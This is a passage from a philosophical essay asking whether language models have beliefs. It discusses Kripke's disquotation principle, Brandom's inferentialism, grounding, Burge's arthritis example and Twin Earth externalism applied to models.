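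The sincerity condition excludes lying, acting and irony. People assume that others are sincere until they see a sign that they aren't, such as a motive to lie. A user can look for similar signs with a model, such as an instruction to play a flat-earther or a question that makes the desired answer obvious. The user can do this without first deciding whether models have beliefs.

The presumption that speakers believe the sentences they say correctly is weaker for models than for people. It rests on long experience of human speakers, and posttraining gives a model a reason other than belief to produce acceptable sentences, since it rewarded answers that raters liked. A defender of the presumption can reply that children also learn to talk through approval and correction, and they grow up believing much of what they say. Their example shows that this kind of training is compatible with belief,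 but not that it produces belief.

Kripke also gave a stronger version of the principle, which says that a speaker who isn't reticent is disposed to assent to a sentence if and only if she believes it. If such a speaker isn't disposed to assent, we can infer that she lacks the belief. This inference is of little use with chatbots, because developers train them to decline or hedge on some topics, which amounts to reticence.

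Kripke then used the disquotation principle to raise a puzzle about belief. Pierre, who lives in France and speaks only French, has heard about London and assents to "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an unattractive part of London and picks up English from his neighbours. He doesn't realise that this is the same city, and he assents to "London is not pretty". If translation preserves what he said, Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it isn't, yet he has made no mistake in logic. Kripke thought that such cases strain the practice of attributing beliefs, perhaps until it breaks down. A model that said in French that London is pretty and denied it in English would raise the same puzzle, but if it could also translate "Londres", the conflict couldn't be explained by its not knowing that the two names refer to the same city. The disquotation principle works for ordinary speakers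 in ordinary circumstances, and a model may not be an ordinary speaker.

### Assertion as a move in a game

Under Kripke's principle, assent is a sign of belief. Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), instead explains belief through the practice of making and challenging claims. On his theory, inferentialism, a sentence's meaning lies in what can be inferred from it, what supports it and what it rules out. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that the theory suits language models. Brandom puts the norms of language before the contents of minds, so one can apply his theory without first deciding whether models have intentions. Arai and Tsugawa also admit that the theory fits awkwardly with how models process language, which involves numbers rather than sentences.

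For Brandom, to assert something is to take on a commitment. The speaker allows others to use the sentence as a premise and accepts responsibility for defending it if they challenge it. Listeners keep score by tracking what each speaker is committed to, including consequences she hasn't noticed, and which of those commitments she is entitled to because she has good reasons or a reliable source. Someone who asserts a lucky guess is committed to it without being entitled to it. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other.

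Suppose a user in a ski hut at 3,000 metres asks a model why the rice is taking so long. The user's score for the model might change as follows.

| What happens | What the model is committed to | Whether it is entitled to this |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. | The sentence and its consequences, such as that the water in the hut boils below 100 °C | Yes, by default |
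| The user reports that a thermometer in the boiling pot reads 100 °C. | No change | In doubt, because the reading is incompatible with one of those consequences |
| The model explains that the air pressure is lower and suggests testing the thermometer in melting ice. | Also the claim about pressure | Partly restored, because the model has given a reason |
| The thermometer reads 10 °C in the ice, and the user withdraws the objection. | No change | Yes |

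The user might then tell a companion that the beans will need longer too. If the companion asks why, the user can give the reason or refer the companion to the source. The companion keeps a separate score, and someone who trusted the thermometer would have scored the exchange differently.

Brandom prefers to talk of "doxastic commitments" because "belief" can mean either what a person would openly accept or everything that follows from it. If belief is this kind of commitment, premise 3 becomes much easier to defend, since asserting the sentence already involves taking on the commitment. But it is then unclear whether the model took on a commitment or the user merely treated it as if it had. Brandom contrasts speakers with a parrot that says "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot is reliable, but it hasn't claimed anything, because it can't tell that red things are coloured or that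 they aren't green. A model is far better than the parrot at drawing inferences, but it is harder to say whether it can be responsible for a claim.

### Tracking a norm and answering for it

Leighton (2025), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that models already take part in linguistic practice, but only partly. In Leighton's terms, they have norm-sensitivity, because they can track norms and adapt to them, but lack norm-responsibility, the capacity to recognise norms as binding on oneself, own one's commitments and be accountable for them.

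In one of Leighton's examples, a user asks what Paris is known for, and the model lists the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. When the user explains that they meant Paris, Texas, the model apologises and describes that town instead. In another, a user points out that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney, and the model agrees, but it might repeat the mistake if the conversation is reset. Leighton concludes that the correction was a local adjustment and that no commitment changed. The model's sentences are "commitment-apt", meaning that they can function as claims in a conversation, but the commitments belong to the people who build, deploy and use the system.

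Other critics would deny that models are even sensitive to norms. Planets keep to regular orbits without following a rule, and a system trained on text by people who follow norms will tend to produce text that conforms to them, whether or not it follows them itself. On this view, Leighton mistakes regularity for participation. Answering this objection would require showing that a model adjusts because it has broken a norm. The Paris and Canberra examples don't show this, because the user is right in both, so a model that gave way to every objection would behave the same way. A better test would be a user who wrongly insists that water boils at 100 °C everywhere. A model that apologised would be responding only to the objection, while one that kept to its claim and explained the effect of air pressure would be responding to something closer to the norm.

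Leighton also argues that neither written reasoning nor long-term memory can give a model norm-responsibility. A model can reason its way to one answer to a moral dilemma, then reach the opposite answer in a new conversation without feeling any pressure to reconcile them. Memory lets it retrieve its earlier statements, but retrieving a statement is different from taking responsibility for it. Leighton limits these claims to current systems and their training, which is hard to reconcile with his further claim that better training won't turn a tool into an agent because the difference is conceptual. Developers could train a system with a lasting memory to check new statements against old ones and to retract or defend them where they conflict. If that system still lacked norm-responsibility, the missing ingredient must be self-consciousness, and a model's conduct in conversation would no longer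 settle whether it is norm-responsible.

Someone with severe amnesia can't reconcile today's statements with yesterday's either, but she still believes the kettle in front of her is hot. So a model's lack of lasting commitments may be a good reason not to treat it as a responsible adviser, but not a good reason to deny that it has beliefs. Leighton assumes from the start that models form no beliefs, so the distinction can't be used to prove that they don't.

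A more direct argument from norms concerns belief itself rather than assertion. Its main premise goes back to Bernard Williams, who wrote in "Deciding to Believe" (1973) that beliefs aim at truth. Later philosophers expressed this as the norm that a belief is correct only if it is true. A sceptic can add that a state counts as a belief only if its owner is subject to this norm, and that models can't be subject to any norm because they can't recognise an obligation. It would follow that models have no beliefs, however well they talk.

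The weak point is the phrase "subject to", which can be read in two ways. If being subject to the norm that one ought to believe truths requires recognising it, dogs and toddlers have no beliefs. Yet a dog that barks at the wrong tree is mistaken about where the cat is, even though it has no idea of the norm. Donald Davidson doubted that creatures without language could have beliefs, but most people would be reluctant to accept that dogs and toddlers have none. If being subject to the norm requires only that a belief can be mistaken and that it responds to evidence, some models might qualify. One could test this by giving a model new evidence and checking whether its later answers and plans change appropriately.

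### Can a model assert anything?

Premise 3 starts from sincere assertion, so it wouldn't apply to models if they couldn't assert. Williams gave a reason to think they can't. He held that asserting involves deciding whether to say what one believes, so a system that makes no such decisions can't assert. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller replied to this kind of argument in 2020 with the example of an airport loudspeaker. Passengers gain the same knowledge in the same way whether an employee or a computer makes the announcement. It seems to matter little whether the computer's announcement is called an assertion or a "quasi-assertion".

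Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, looks for a difference that does matter. Almotahari uses "assertion" to mean speech that directly transmits knowledge when people cooperate in an inquiry.

1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to the other person's conversational goal and to act accordingly.
2. Current models are incapable of discursive respect, so they can't speak cooperatively.
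3. Asserting requires an ability to transmit knowledge in the way that successful human assertions do, which requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
4. So current models can't assert.

The case for step 2 depends on what people in a conversation owe each other. Almotahari imagines asking a lost stranger at a station whether she needs help and, when she says yes, telling her that one was just curious and wishing her luck. That would be disrespectful, and so would walking away from a friend in the middle of her sentence. But a user who closes the tab while a chatbot is still writing owes it no apology. Respect within a joint project has to be returned, so if the chatbot had discursive respect for the user, the user would owe it respect too. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot has no discursive respect for the user.

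This inference seems too quick. Almotahari suggests that people owe discursive respect to creatures that disrespect can harm, for example by making them feel small. If so, the closed tab may show only that a chatbot can't be hurt in this way. The chatbot could still be disposed to give weight to the user's goal, which is how Almotahari defines discursive respect, and developers use posttraining to instil something very like this. Almotahari replies that a state with no claim to respect in return would lack the significance of real respect. But then the argument depends on whether models have a moral status, and it is strange to have to know that before deciding whether a model has asserted that water boils at 90 °C.

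Almotahari also uses the argument against Mandelkern and Linzen, who suggested that models' words refer if the models belong to a linguistic community. Almotahari says that members of such a community can speak cooperatively with each other and models can't, so models don't belong to one. But Almotahari accepts that very young children don't speak cooperatively in this sense either, and most people would count a talkative two-year-old as at least a junior member.

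Children are also relevant to premise 3, because a two-year-old who says that the cat is under the bed presumably believes it, whether or not she has made an assertion in Almotahari's technical sense. Almotahari accepts that models might have many kinds of propositional attitudes. So even if the argument succeeds, it rules out one way of arguing that a model believes the mountain sentence but does not show that the model lacks that belief.

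### From an answer to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, take a different route, which begins with things people say about chatbots every day. Ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, and it understands the question and answers it. They treat this as an observation rather than a theory, and then add a series of links between one mental feature and another. The links that lead to belief are:

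- anything that keeps giving the right answers to different questions about a subject has knowledge of that subject;
- anything that knows something also believes it.

Cappelen and Dever then argue from answering to action, from action to intentions, and from intentions to goals, and conclude that models are "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agents". By this reasoning, a model that answers questions about altitude, pressure cookers and pasta would know that water boils at a lower temperature in the ski hut, and would therefore believe it.

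Some who argue that language models have beliefs treat answering questions as strong evidence of a mind, without claiming that having a mind consists in answering questions. Finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife is similarly strong evidence that he is the murderer. He might be innocent, but that possibility alone gives the police no reason to change their minds. Likewise, philosophers can imagine mindless systems that behave just like people, but this shows only that the evidence could mislead. A critic has to identify something that models lack and explain why belief requires it.

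Cappelen and Dever imagine Adam, who agrees that Claude answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that it knows the answer. They reply that teachers find out what students know by asking them questions, and that Claude's run of correct answers would look like a fluke if it knew nothing. The point about teachers is fair, but Adam can explain the correct answers without calling them a fluke. A printed encyclopaedia is reliably right about capitals because the people who wrote it knew geography. Adam can say that Claude is right because the people who wrote its training text knew the answers, at least for questions that the text already answers.

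Cappelen and Dever defend their starting point by arguing that people are excellent at detecting minds. Hardly anyone has talked to a person for an hour and then discovered that the person had no mind, or mistaken a pavement for something that thinks. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that people might really be detecting other humans, who nearly always have minds. If so, people's good record would be weak evidence that they can judge minds in anything else. The worry is serious, because people built that record almost entirely in a world where only humans could hold a conversation.

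In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) urged more caution about the same kind of everyday talk. In his example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. She gets the same answer from BOT, a simple question-answering system built on a language model. Bob and BOT differ in important ways, even though it is natural to say that both knew the answer. Bob understands that Alice wants to know and that his answer will affect what she believes, and he could check it in an atlas or argue about it. The model inside BOT calculates which words are likely to come next. Shanahan says that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He compares this to knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", where there is no corresponding fact about the world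 to know. He argues that to have any beliefs about the shared world, a system must be able to update them using evidence from that world.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explains that the claim was about when the word "belief" is appropriate. Some readers had taken it to mean that models are mere word predictors and could never believe anything. The word originally belongs to situations like one in which someone wonders whether a pot is full of water, goes over, looks in and reports back. A bare model that only outputs probabilities is very far from this situation. A chatbot is somewhat closer, and systems that can see images, search the web, run code or control a robot are closer still. With each addition, people need fewer caveats when they talk about the system's beliefs.

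By Shanahan's standard, the case for talking about belief is stronger for the assistants of 2026 than it was for BOT, since many of them can look things up and change their answers. Cappelen and Dever would say the caveats were never needed. They and Shanahan disagree largely about how much of the human setting in which people learned the word "belief" has to be present before people can use the word literally.

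In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine the argument that next-token prediction already explains a model's apparent assertions, so we needn't suppose it has beliefs. The argument works only if the two explanations compete and the one without beliefs is better. Often they don't compete. Explaining a hiker's decision to pack more fuel in terms of neurons doesn't show that her beliefs played no part in it. The explanation from prediction is also uninformative because it fits any output, including the false claim that water boils at a higher temperature on a mountain. Attributing to the model the belief that water boils at a lower temperature there at least predicts what it will say about related matters, such as how long pasta takes to cook.

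The same researchers accept that some explanations do compete. A model that describes its feelings may do so because its training text is full of people describing theirs. A sceptic could say the same of the mountain sentence, which must appear in many cookery books. If the model were only repeating that sentence, we would not need to suppose that the model believed it. Repetition becomes a worse explanation as the questions differ more from the training text. But Grzankowski and colleagues point out that developers rarely disclose that text, and that nobody has settled how new a question has to be.

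Failing a new question doesn't necessarily show that a model can't reason. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon at the hospital says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Models gave this answer even when users changed the riddle so that the mother had died, so they seemed to be repeating the familiar answer. People make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's, and we don't usually conclude from this that they can't reason.

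Grzankowski and colleagues take a more modest position than Cappelen and Dever. They treat everyday talk about what chatbots believe as evidence, which other findings can overturn, and they apply this approach only to states that don't require much of their owner. Their example of an undemanding account of belief is the philosopher Jerry Fodor's, on which a belief is an internal state that has content and plays the causal role of a belief. On that account, a model's good answers are a reason to look for such a state inside it, though the search could fail.

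### What models know about asserting

Zheng and colleagues used Moore's paradox to test what models have learned about one norm, that people should assert only what they believe. They asked 11 models with downloadable weights, and Claude Haiku 5.5, whether it made sense for a woman named Robin to say sincerely, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Rewording the second half or inserting other words in the middle generally didn't make the models more likely to accept the sentence, so they weren't just recognising a familiar string of words.

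Acceptance rose sharply when Robin was in a classroom, where she read the first half of the sentence from a worksheet and added the second half as her own comment. Two other sentences served as controls to check whether the classroom simply made models more tolerant of anything Robin said.

| Sentence in the classroom | Change in acceptance, reasoning on | Change in acceptance, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
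| "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" (Robin reads the first half) | +53 points | +40 points |
| "The side gate is closed, but that's okay" | +6 points | +15 points |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" (not on the worksheet) | −4 points | +10 points |

The classroom setting made a large difference only when Robin was reading the first half of a Moorean sentence aloud instead of asserting it. So on average, the models distinguished asserting from reading aloud, which is a substantial part of knowing the norm.

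In a further test, Zheng and colleagues examined how models reach such judgments. They described 12 situations that Robin might be in, with different facts, evidence and beliefs. Each model rated how likely she was to say various things in each situation and, separately, how likely she was to be in each situation given what she had said. A listener who understands people by working out why they would speak should give matching ratings. When Robin says a sentence, such a listener should consider only the situations in which she might say it.

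The models' answers mostly didn't match. The typical mismatch involved someone who disbelieves something despite good evidence. Robin, for example, has inspection results showing that a glass skywalk is safe but is too frightened to believe it. Most models ruled out her saying the Moorean sentence, yet many of them accepted her situation as an explanation once she had said it. Turning reasoning on made such mismatches more common in every model family, affecting between 27 and 58 per cent of the situations in which a model had ruled the sentence out. Only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning mode had no mismatches.

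The models' written reasoning also suggests that they rely on a remembered rule. When the sentence appeared without context, the models rejected it in 70 per cent of the reasoning traces by citing Moore's paradox or the principle that sincere assertion implies belief. No trace in any setting the researchers examined contained an argument from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could properly assert. In the skywalk case, Claude Haiku 5.5 cited the rule every time and rejected the sentence on that basis about half the time, although the context made it acceptable. Zheng and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and that larger commercial models might behave differently.

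The task may also cause some of the mismatch. Someone who learns that Robin has said something very odd has to look for an explanation, even an unlikely one, and might settle on a situation where they would never have predicted the remark. Ratings from people on the same questions would show how unusual the models' answers are.

All the questions were about Robin, so the study tests whether models know the norm and can apply it to someone else. A football fan can know the offside rule without being bound by it, because she isn't playing. A child can also be bound by the norm against saying what she doesn't believe, and mostly keep to it, long before she can explain what is wrong with a Moorean sentence. To find out whether the norm governs a model's own assertions, researchers would have to check whether the model relies elsewhere on what it says in its own voice, and whether it withdraws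 those claims when it has stopped relying on them.

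## Do beliefs require links to the world that models lack?

Even if a model relied on everything it asserted, someone could object that a belief about water requires some connection with water, and that a language model has only dealt with text. This objection draws on externalism, the view that what a belief is about depends partly on the believer's surroundings. If externalism is true, a system with the wrong surroundings may have no beliefs about water. The best reply in defense of the community-norm argument is that a believer's surroundings include other people.

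### Arthritis in the thigh

The reply rests on an argument that Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, set out in three steps.

1. A man has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He thinks that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have than liver cancer. He also thinks, wrongly, that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. He is surprised, gives up the idea and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.
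2. Now imagine the same man, with the same body, the same aches and the same history of hearing and saying the word, in a community where doctors and dictionaries apply "arthritis" more broadly, so that it covers the trouble in his thigh.
3. In that community "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis, and the man has no other word that does. He therefore has no beliefs about arthritis. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief, which may well be true.

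Nothing inside the man differs between the two cases, so Burge concludes that the content of his beliefs depends partly on how other people use words. Unlike Putnam's Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes is different, Burge's second case changes only how people use the word. Burge notes that even if the man had died right after telling the doctor about his thigh, before hearing the correction, his beliefs would still have been about arthritis.

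Some critics say that the man has his own concept, which covers ailments in the thigh, so what he tells the doctor is true in his sense of the word. But he then takes it back, which he would have no reason to do if it were true. Other critics doubt that he has misunderstood the word. He may only be wrong about where the disease can occur, as he might be wrong about whether it is infectious. If so, Burge's example shows less about how badly someone can misunderstand a word and still share the beliefs that others express with it.

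The photocopied page supported the community-norm argument only by showing that a community can fix what printed words mean. If the argument from Burge's patient works, a community can also fix what someone believes, even someone who would fail a simple test on the definition. A model that has never touched water might likewise have beliefs about water because it uses the word as English speakers do.

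### What the patient already has

Burge's argument assumes that the man has beliefs and concerns only which ones he has. A photocopier in the second community would print pages on which "arthritis" had the broader meaning, but it would have no beliefs. So the argument can't show that a model has beliefs. It can at most show that if a model has them, its lack of experience doesn't prevent them from being about water or arthritis.

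The patient is also rational, generally competent in English and well acquainted with the disease. He doesn't know the definition, but he knows what arthritis feels like. A model can recite the definition, the causes and the treatments, but it has no joints that could hurt, which some may consider a worse gap than the patient's. Still, someone can share a concept without having the experience most people associate with it. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing as an infant, yet she earned a degree and wrote books, and few people would say that she didn't understand the word "red". Her case doesn't settle the matter for models, because she could touch, taste and smell, and a text-only model has no senses.

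The willingness of Burge's patient to accept correction may matter most. Cappelen and Dever (2024) point out in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that externalism fits human languages partly because of how people happen to behave. If speakers ignored experts and stuck to their own definitions, Burge's argument would fail for their language. Whether the argument extends to models therefore depends partly on how models respond to correction.

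A base model only continues documents, so it has little usage of its own to correct. It will write more complaints of arthritis in the thigh if it is continuing a forum thread full of them, and describe arthritis as a disease of the joints if it is continuing a rheumatology textbook. An assistant uses the word more consistently and is more likely to explain the definition than to get it wrong. It can also adopt a new definition that a user supplies, though only for that conversation unless it has memory. If rheumatologists redefined the word, the assistant would need to find the new definition in a document or wait for its developers to retrain it. A critic could say that the developers are then the ones deferring. But the patient who dies in the doctor's office never changes his usage either, and Burge still credits him with beliefs about arthritis because he would have changed it.

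People can also share a concept without correcting each other. Someone who can't recognise a nightingale can keep track of nightingales by relying on a friend who can, and her thoughts are still about nightingales. A chatbot can keep track of a user's headache in a similar way, by relying on what the user types. Both cases assume that something inside the listener does the tracking, and a critic may deny that a language model contains anything that does this.

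### Getting out of the dictionary

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this denial with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the signals. Then it cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. It has never seen a coconut, so it seems to mean nothing by "coconut", however well it replies. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would eventually give itself away, for example when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now handle such questions, but the worry about meaning would remain even if the octopus could answer them all.

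Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, state the worry more generally by asking how vectors, the lists of numbers a model computes from words, could be about anything outside the model without a human reader to interpret them. The question updates an older one about computer programs that manipulate symbols. Stevan Harnad compared that older problem in 1990 to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words.

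Researchers often say that a model needs "grounding", but Coelho Mollo and Millière find that they use the word for five different things.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation of "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Representations of how dogs look, sound and feel |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
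| Epistemic | Facts about dogs in a database |

Only referential grounding connects a representation to the world. Other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another, which leaves open what connects the second one to the world. A stored image of a dog, for example, is also just numbers until something makes it an image of a dog.

So giving a model pictures doesn't automatically solve the problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would link "dog" to barks and wagging tails in great detail. But it would still have only recordings of people's encounters with dogs, just as a language model has only people's writing. The same problem remains when a model is attached to a robot if the robot's successes and failures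 play no part in training the model.

A resemblance between a model's vectors and the world isn't enough to link them. A model's vectors for colour words might be arranged like the colours themselves, with "red" nearer to "orange" than to "green", but mappings between two sets of things are easy to find. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that two networks can have similar internal geometry while responding to different properties of their inputs.

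According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, philosophers largely agree that a representation must carry information about what it represents and must have acquired the right kind of function. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke doesn't in itself represent fire and can't misrepresent it. Certain neurons in the visual cortex evolved to detect edges. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents because it has failed to perform its function. A representation can even fail often. Prey animals frequently react to predators that aren't there, since a false alarm does them less harm than a missed attack.

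Language models can meet the information requirement indirectly, because the people who wrote their training text were responding to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare the models to the many people who have only heard or read about enriched uranium but can still think about it.

### From predicting words to describing the world

The function requirement is harder to meet. Philosophers have had doubts about it since the time of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). Developers trained GPT-3 to predict words, so its internal states seem to have the function of tracking words. When it correctly answers "Richard I" to the question of who was king of England before John, it may represent only which words are likely to come next, as in Shanahan's example of Burundi. That would also explain why it tends to repeat popular misconceptions. Using the model for history quizzes doesn't change the function of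 its parts, just as using a shoe to drive in a nail doesn't make hammering the function of its heel.

The same reasoning is more favourable to some chatbots. A chatbot built to diagnose patients will do its job well only if it keeps track of their rashes and headaches. Some of its states would then have the function of carrying information about rashes, even though it learns about them only through text.

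Coelho Mollo and Millière think that posttraining can give an ordinary language model this kind of function. They call predicting the next token the model's proximate function, the immediate task through which it does other things. In posttraining, people rank the model's answers partly by whether they are true, so whether "Water boils at a higher temperature on a mountain" ranks well depends on how water behaves. The model acquires the further function of saying true things, and it misrepresents the world when it says something false. The two positions therefore disagree less than they seem to, because the doubt was about systems that only predict text, and the assistants people use today have had much further training.

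But raters reward what they believe, which isn't always true. If most of them shared a misconception, training would teach the model to repeat it, because doing so would earn approval. A critic can therefore say that the model's function is to produce answers people approve of. Frogs raise a similar puzzle. They snap at any small dark thing that moves, so their behaviour fits two descriptions of their visual system: it detects flies, or it detects small dark moving things. The first description is better because frogs survived by eating flies. There is a similar argument that a model's function is to produce true answers, since developers want raters to favour them, but it is weaker because approval is what directly changed the weights. The argument would be stronger if the reward bypassed human opinion, for instance if a developer rewarded a model's predictions about boiling water according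 to a thermometer reading.

Grindrod objected that posttraining seems too marginal to decide whether a model's words mean anything. That objection is much weaker here, because the function requirement applies to the model's internal states. A base model's words can inherit their meaning from English, as the words on a photocopy do, even if nothing inside the model has the function of tracking water. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that examples in a prompt can set a temporary standard of correctness. For example, a user might give a model several colour names with their numerical codes and ask for the code of another colour. Any resulting representation would last only as long as the task.

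Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that any of this gives a model understanding. Neurons that detect edges represent edges without knowing anything about them. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a model's lack of direct contact with the world is not a decisive reason to deny that it has beliefs about water, but a belief still requires more than a state that represents water.

### Two models with identical weights

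Suppose a developer on Earth trains a model on everything people there wrote in English up to 1750, and a developer on Twin Earth does the same. Nobody on either planet knew what the liquid in the lakes was made of, so the two collections of text match letter for letter. The developers use the same network design and random starting point, and their raters are duplicates who give identical rankings, so the finished models have exactly the same weights.

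Each model prints "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain" when asked about cooking in the mountains. The Earth model's sentence is about H₂O and the Twin Earth model's sentence is about XYZ, according to the norms of the communities that wrote their training text. If the community-norm argument works, only the Earth model believes that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, while the Twin Earth model has a belief about XYZ.

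No internal test could reveal this difference. A probe that picked out the "water" state in one model would pick out the same state in the other, and changing that state would alter both models' answers in the same way. If someone mixed up the two hard drives, engineers could not tell from the weights which model had the beliefs about water. They would need outside information, such as a label on the drive.

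Externalists accept the same result for people, so they would not treat it as a reason to reject the argument. History also determines what some other things are. A perfect forgery of a banknote, for example, would be physically identical to a real one but still counterfeit, because it didn't come from the mint.

Models add a complication because they are routinely copied and moved. Suppose the Earth developer sends a copy of the weights to Twin Earth, where it answers questions about the local lakes and kettles. Its training connects "water" with H₂O, but its new users apply the word to XYZ. A similar question arises about a person who emigrates there, and many philosophers would say that her word gradually comes to refer to XYZ as she lives among its speakers. A model with fixed weights doesn't gradually change. One could say that it keeps its old beliefs for ever, or that what it believes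 depends on whom it is talking to, but neither answer is satisfactory. Cappelen and Dever raise a related difficulty about what counts as a duplicate of an AI system. If each model could search its own planet's libraries, and chemists there had since analysed the liquid, the two would soon give different answers about what water is made of. It is unclear whether a library that a model constantly consults is part of the model or part of its surroundings.

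### What the difference explains

Both models tell a hiker to pack extra fuel because of the same internal processes. The difference between having a belief about H₂O and having one about XYZ doesn't seem to explain anything either model does. *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* recounts that Burge nevertheless took his thought experiments to undermine the view that psychology should classify mental states by what is inside the individual.

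An externalist can reply that the wide content of a model's beliefs adds little to predictions of its next sentence but matters more for explaining whether acting on that sentence will work. The models' shared internal states explain why each printed the advice. But to explain why the hiker's rice was properly cooked, we also have to mention that the model was right about the liquid in her pot, which on Earth is H₂O.

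Externalism also makes it harder to read a model's beliefs from its internal states. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes the long-term goal of thought logging, in which a system would take a full description of an AI's computations and list what the AI believed and wanted from moment to moment. The log might include the goal of winning a chess game and 80 per cent confidence that a certain move would win it. A thought log for the Twin Earth model would be wrong if it listed a belief about water, and no one could detect the mistake from the model's computations alone.

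Chalmers suggests three ways to handle this. The logging system could receive facts about the model's environment as well as its computations, though it isn't obvious which facts to include, and some may be unknown. It could record only narrow content, which the two models share. Or it could use environmental facts when they are available and descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" when they aren't. Chalmers thinks these descriptions would usually lose little explanatory power. With a language model, though, it is hard to say what place "here" refers to. The computer that runs it may be thousands of miles from its users, and there is no special reason to think the model is talking about the liquid in the data centre's cooling pipes.

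In practice, the obstacle is smaller than the two-planet example suggests, because interpreters and models are both on Earth, and "water" already refers to H₂O when an interpreter writes it in a log. Chalmers also thinks that language models arguably inherit the meanings of the language they use, although he finds it tricky to say whether their attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world. Serious difficulties arise when speakers on the same planet use a word differently, as in Burge's example. A probe might find the state that leads a medical chatbot to write "arthritis", but an interpreter would still need to know whose usage of the word to apply.

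### Whose usage counts?

Burge's patient lives in one community at a time, but a model's training text comes from many, including British and Canadian speakers, doctors and patients, and people who died centuries ago. When a model writes that there is something in the boot, either the British or the Canadian meaning might apply. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* holds that a speaker's intention determines which meaning applies, but accepts that the audience limits what she can intend. Someone in Toronto can't use the sentence to say that there is something in the back of the car, because she has no reason to expect Canadians to understand her. The audience could also help determine what a model's sentence means. If a user in Leeds asks where the spare tyre is, the conversation makes the British meaning the obvious one.

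The audience is a better guide to what a sentence means than to what a model believes. If an assistant tells a British user that the tyre is in the boot and an American user that it is in the trunk, it would be natural to credit the assistant with the same belief both times. The norms of each conversation determine which words express the belief, but the belief itself shouldn't change with each new user.

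Experts sometimes disagree about what a word means. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto, and some planetary scientists still reject it. If a model writes that Pluto isn't a planet, deferring to experts doesn't settle whether the claim is true, because they are divided. The model could follow one group or state which definition it is using. If it does neither, there may be no precise fact about what it believes. The same is true of many people with opinions about Pluto, so this isn't a special reason to deny that models have beliefs.

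A newer problem is that models now help to write the text from which people and later models learn. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) collects estimates that writers used language models on at least 13.5 per cent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and that by late that year models had assisted with about 14 per cent of the text in United Nations press releases and up to 24 per cent of the text in corporate ones. Some evidence also suggests that words typical of chatbots have become more common in people's unscripted speech.

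Liapis and Panagopoulos draw a consequence from Burge and Putnam that others rarely mention. If meaning depends on a community's practices, a technology that takes part in those practices can change what words mean. Suppose chatbots began to use "arthritis" for pain in the thigh, patients copied them, and doctors eventually gave in. The mistake would then be correct usage, much as "beg the question" acquired its newer meaning. On Liapis and Panagopoulos's account, the chatbots would have had no authority to change the word by themselves. The meaning would have changed because people adopted the chatbots' usage and stopped correcting it.

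This leaves people in charge of the standard, provided that they keep checking it. Burge's doctor could correct the patient because, as Burge says, the patient could have found the same correction in any dictionary. If lexicographers compiled the dictionary largely from text that models had written, and the models had learned the word from dictionaries, the two could agree perfectly and both be wrong. Doctors can still examine joints to check the use of "arthritis", but many words have no such independent check.

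### Contents that humans lack

Cappelen and Dever consider whether an AI system might have contents that no human community shares. In their example, people in some region are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give an AI system hospital records, weather data, crime reports, traffic records and other data. It identifies a crucial factor that turns up in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, or it might belong to a category that cuts across "disease", "weather" and everything else people have words for.

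Even a model that writes fluent English could have contents unlike ours. Cappelen and Dever note that a system that prints "Lucie is high risk" could be using human words to express a content of its own, and that a model such as GPT-3 might express something that isn't even true or false. They argue only that these cases are possible, and they reject the idea that just anything could give an AI system content. Someone who claimed that a pet rock meant "it's snowing" because of where its quartz crystals were would have to explain why that arrangement meant anything. Someone who claimed that a model had strange contents would also have to explain why, perhaps by showing how those contents guide what the model does and make its choices open to assessment.

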